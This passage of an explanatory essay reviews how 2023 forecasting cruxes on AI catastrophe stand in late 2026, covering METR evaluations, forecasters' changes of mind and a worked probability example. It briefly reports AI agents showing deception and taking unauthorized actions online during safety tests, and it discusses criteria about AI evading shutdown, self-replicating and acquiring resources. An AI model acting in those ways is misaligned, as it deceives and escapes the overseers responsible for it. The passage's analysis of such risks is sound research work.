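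Readers objected to the essay, including one who used AI every day at work and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), recorded 11 days after the essay, Patel called many of the objections interesting and compelling. He agreed that AI's weakness at learning on the job limits its usefulness, as he had been arguing for a year and a half, but he still expected superintelligence by 2030.

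### The 2023 cruxes so far

Patel was especially impressed by AI's progress in mathematics, which FRI's participants had not expected to matter much to their forecasts of catastrophe. One of the 2023 questions was whether AI would solve a famous open math problem by 2030. Both sides thought this unlikely. If it happened, the median skeptic's forecast would hardly change, and the concerned group's median would fall from 25% to 20%. These forecasts are compatible with Patel's change of mind, which was about when superintelligence would arrive. He gave no new probability of catastrophe.

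The question has not formally resolved, though. Rosenberg and colleagues required a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers to judge that prompts to an AI had produced the key pieces of the solution. The exact wording matters for the other questions too:

| Question for 2030 | What has to happen | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous mathematics problem | It solves the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or a Millennium Prize problem, and the panel agrees that AI found the key pieces | AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, but the question still needs the panel's judgment |
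| Evaluators find dangerous capabilities | METR or a similar group concludes that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild" | METR's findings on automated research do not meet this test |
| AI writes and deploys better AI | It does so without being asked and without permission | Claude leads a growing share of Anthropic's research, but as part of work the company wants done |
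| AI causes a disaster | More than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | The reported security incidents were far smaller |
| Alignment researchers become less worried | Three of Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah halve their estimates | Christiano's latest figure is no lower than his earlier one |
| Superforecasters become more worried | The XPT's superforecasters, surveyed again in 2030, give a median of at least 5% | Cannot resolve before 2030 |

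The question about dangerous capabilities matters most because FRI expected it to bring the two sides together more than any other question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. That threshold concerns AI's ability to speed up AI research, whereas the 2023 question is about replication, resources and shutdown.

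A negative answer may also become less informative. Concerned participants said that years without such a finding would reassure them, but that makes sense only if the tests would have detected the capabilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

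Evaluators' access also matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report, and the company could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change, but an evaluator with only the company's report could not have tested whether a model would evade shutdown.

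Several incidents in 2026 resembled the real-world evidence that skeptics had asked for. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a British evaluation in which AI agents took unauthorized actions online. In September, METR's president told US senators about an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, and about similar patterns across the industry (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). These incidents could change a skeptic's forecast without resolving any of FRI's questions. To find out whether they did, FRI would have to ask the same 11 skeptics again.

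The question about alignment researchers already looks unlikely to resolve positively. Christiano now gives a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz. That forecast is conditional and not limited to the period before 2100, but it doesn't suggest that he has halved his estimate. Soares was still warning about extinction in a talk at Harvard in March 2026. If neither of them halves his estimate, the other three would all have to halve theirs for the question to resolve positively. In 2023, the median concerned participant said that a negative answer would raise their forecast of catastrophe to about 32%.

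In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. FRI did not count this as restricting an initial release, because both models were already public.

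### Untangling events from arguments

The METR report that moved so many people in November was partly an event and partly an argument. METR's staff spent three months inside Anthropic observing how it worked, but their estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration was a guess. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months, and that many people were only then making changes they should have made earlier. If so, much of the movement in November came from people hearing the news from a source they trusted. FRI's participants expected something similar in 2023, when each side said it would learn most from a change of mind among its own peers.

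The changes of mind in November were not independent either. Patel relied on the same METR report as the AI Futures Project, and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of "AI 2027", helped research Patel's essay. Four days after the essay appeared, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that recent events were already shortening his timelines. An interview Patel had just published with Christiano had added to this, he said, and he gave Christiano's words considerable weight because of Christiano's standing in the field. Counting Kokotajlo, Patel and Häggström as three separate readings of the evidence would overstate its strength.

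Arguments have sometimes moved forecast dates as far as events have. In 2025, outside criticism and some of the team's own fixes made the "AI 2027" model's median 27 months later. The new evidence in April 2026 made Kokotajlo's median about 18 months earlier. The comparison is rough because the first figure is for a model and the second is for a person's judgment. But the 2025 critics had found errors that anyone could check, which few debaters do.

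Events do not reliably lead forecasters to agree. Mowshowitz read the same METR report as the AI Futures Project and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the team put it above. Later that month, Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagreed about the next three years when they debated on Patel's podcast.

LEAP could separate the effect of arguments from the effect of events by randomly choosing half its panelists to discuss AI risk with people who disagree with them, then surveying everyone again. Both halves would see the same news, so any difference between their forecasts would be due to the discussions.

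Such a study would have to ask about catastrophe as well as dates. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the time until AI takes over AI research, the time until people can no longer change course, and the time until everyone is dead. A forecaster can expect AI to take over AI research years sooner without thinking it any more likely that everyone will die. Events can even bring the expected dates forward while making catastrophe seem less likely. In 2023, three concerned participants lowered their forecasts of catastrophe because rapid progress had made governments pay attention.

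LEAP's figures give a rough idea of how much a change in the expected speed of AI progress should affect a forecast of catastrophe. Suppose Ana, like LEAP's median expert, gives catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and considers only these two cases. If she thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, her overall forecast is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If the news persuades her that rapid progress is 40% likely, her forecast rises to 5.2%. Now suppose Ben, a skeptic, gives 0.5% and 0.1% in the same two cases. The same news raises his forecast from 0.18% to 0.26%. Ana and Ben agree throughout on how likely rapid progress is, but the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe grows from 3.4 percentage points to 4.9.
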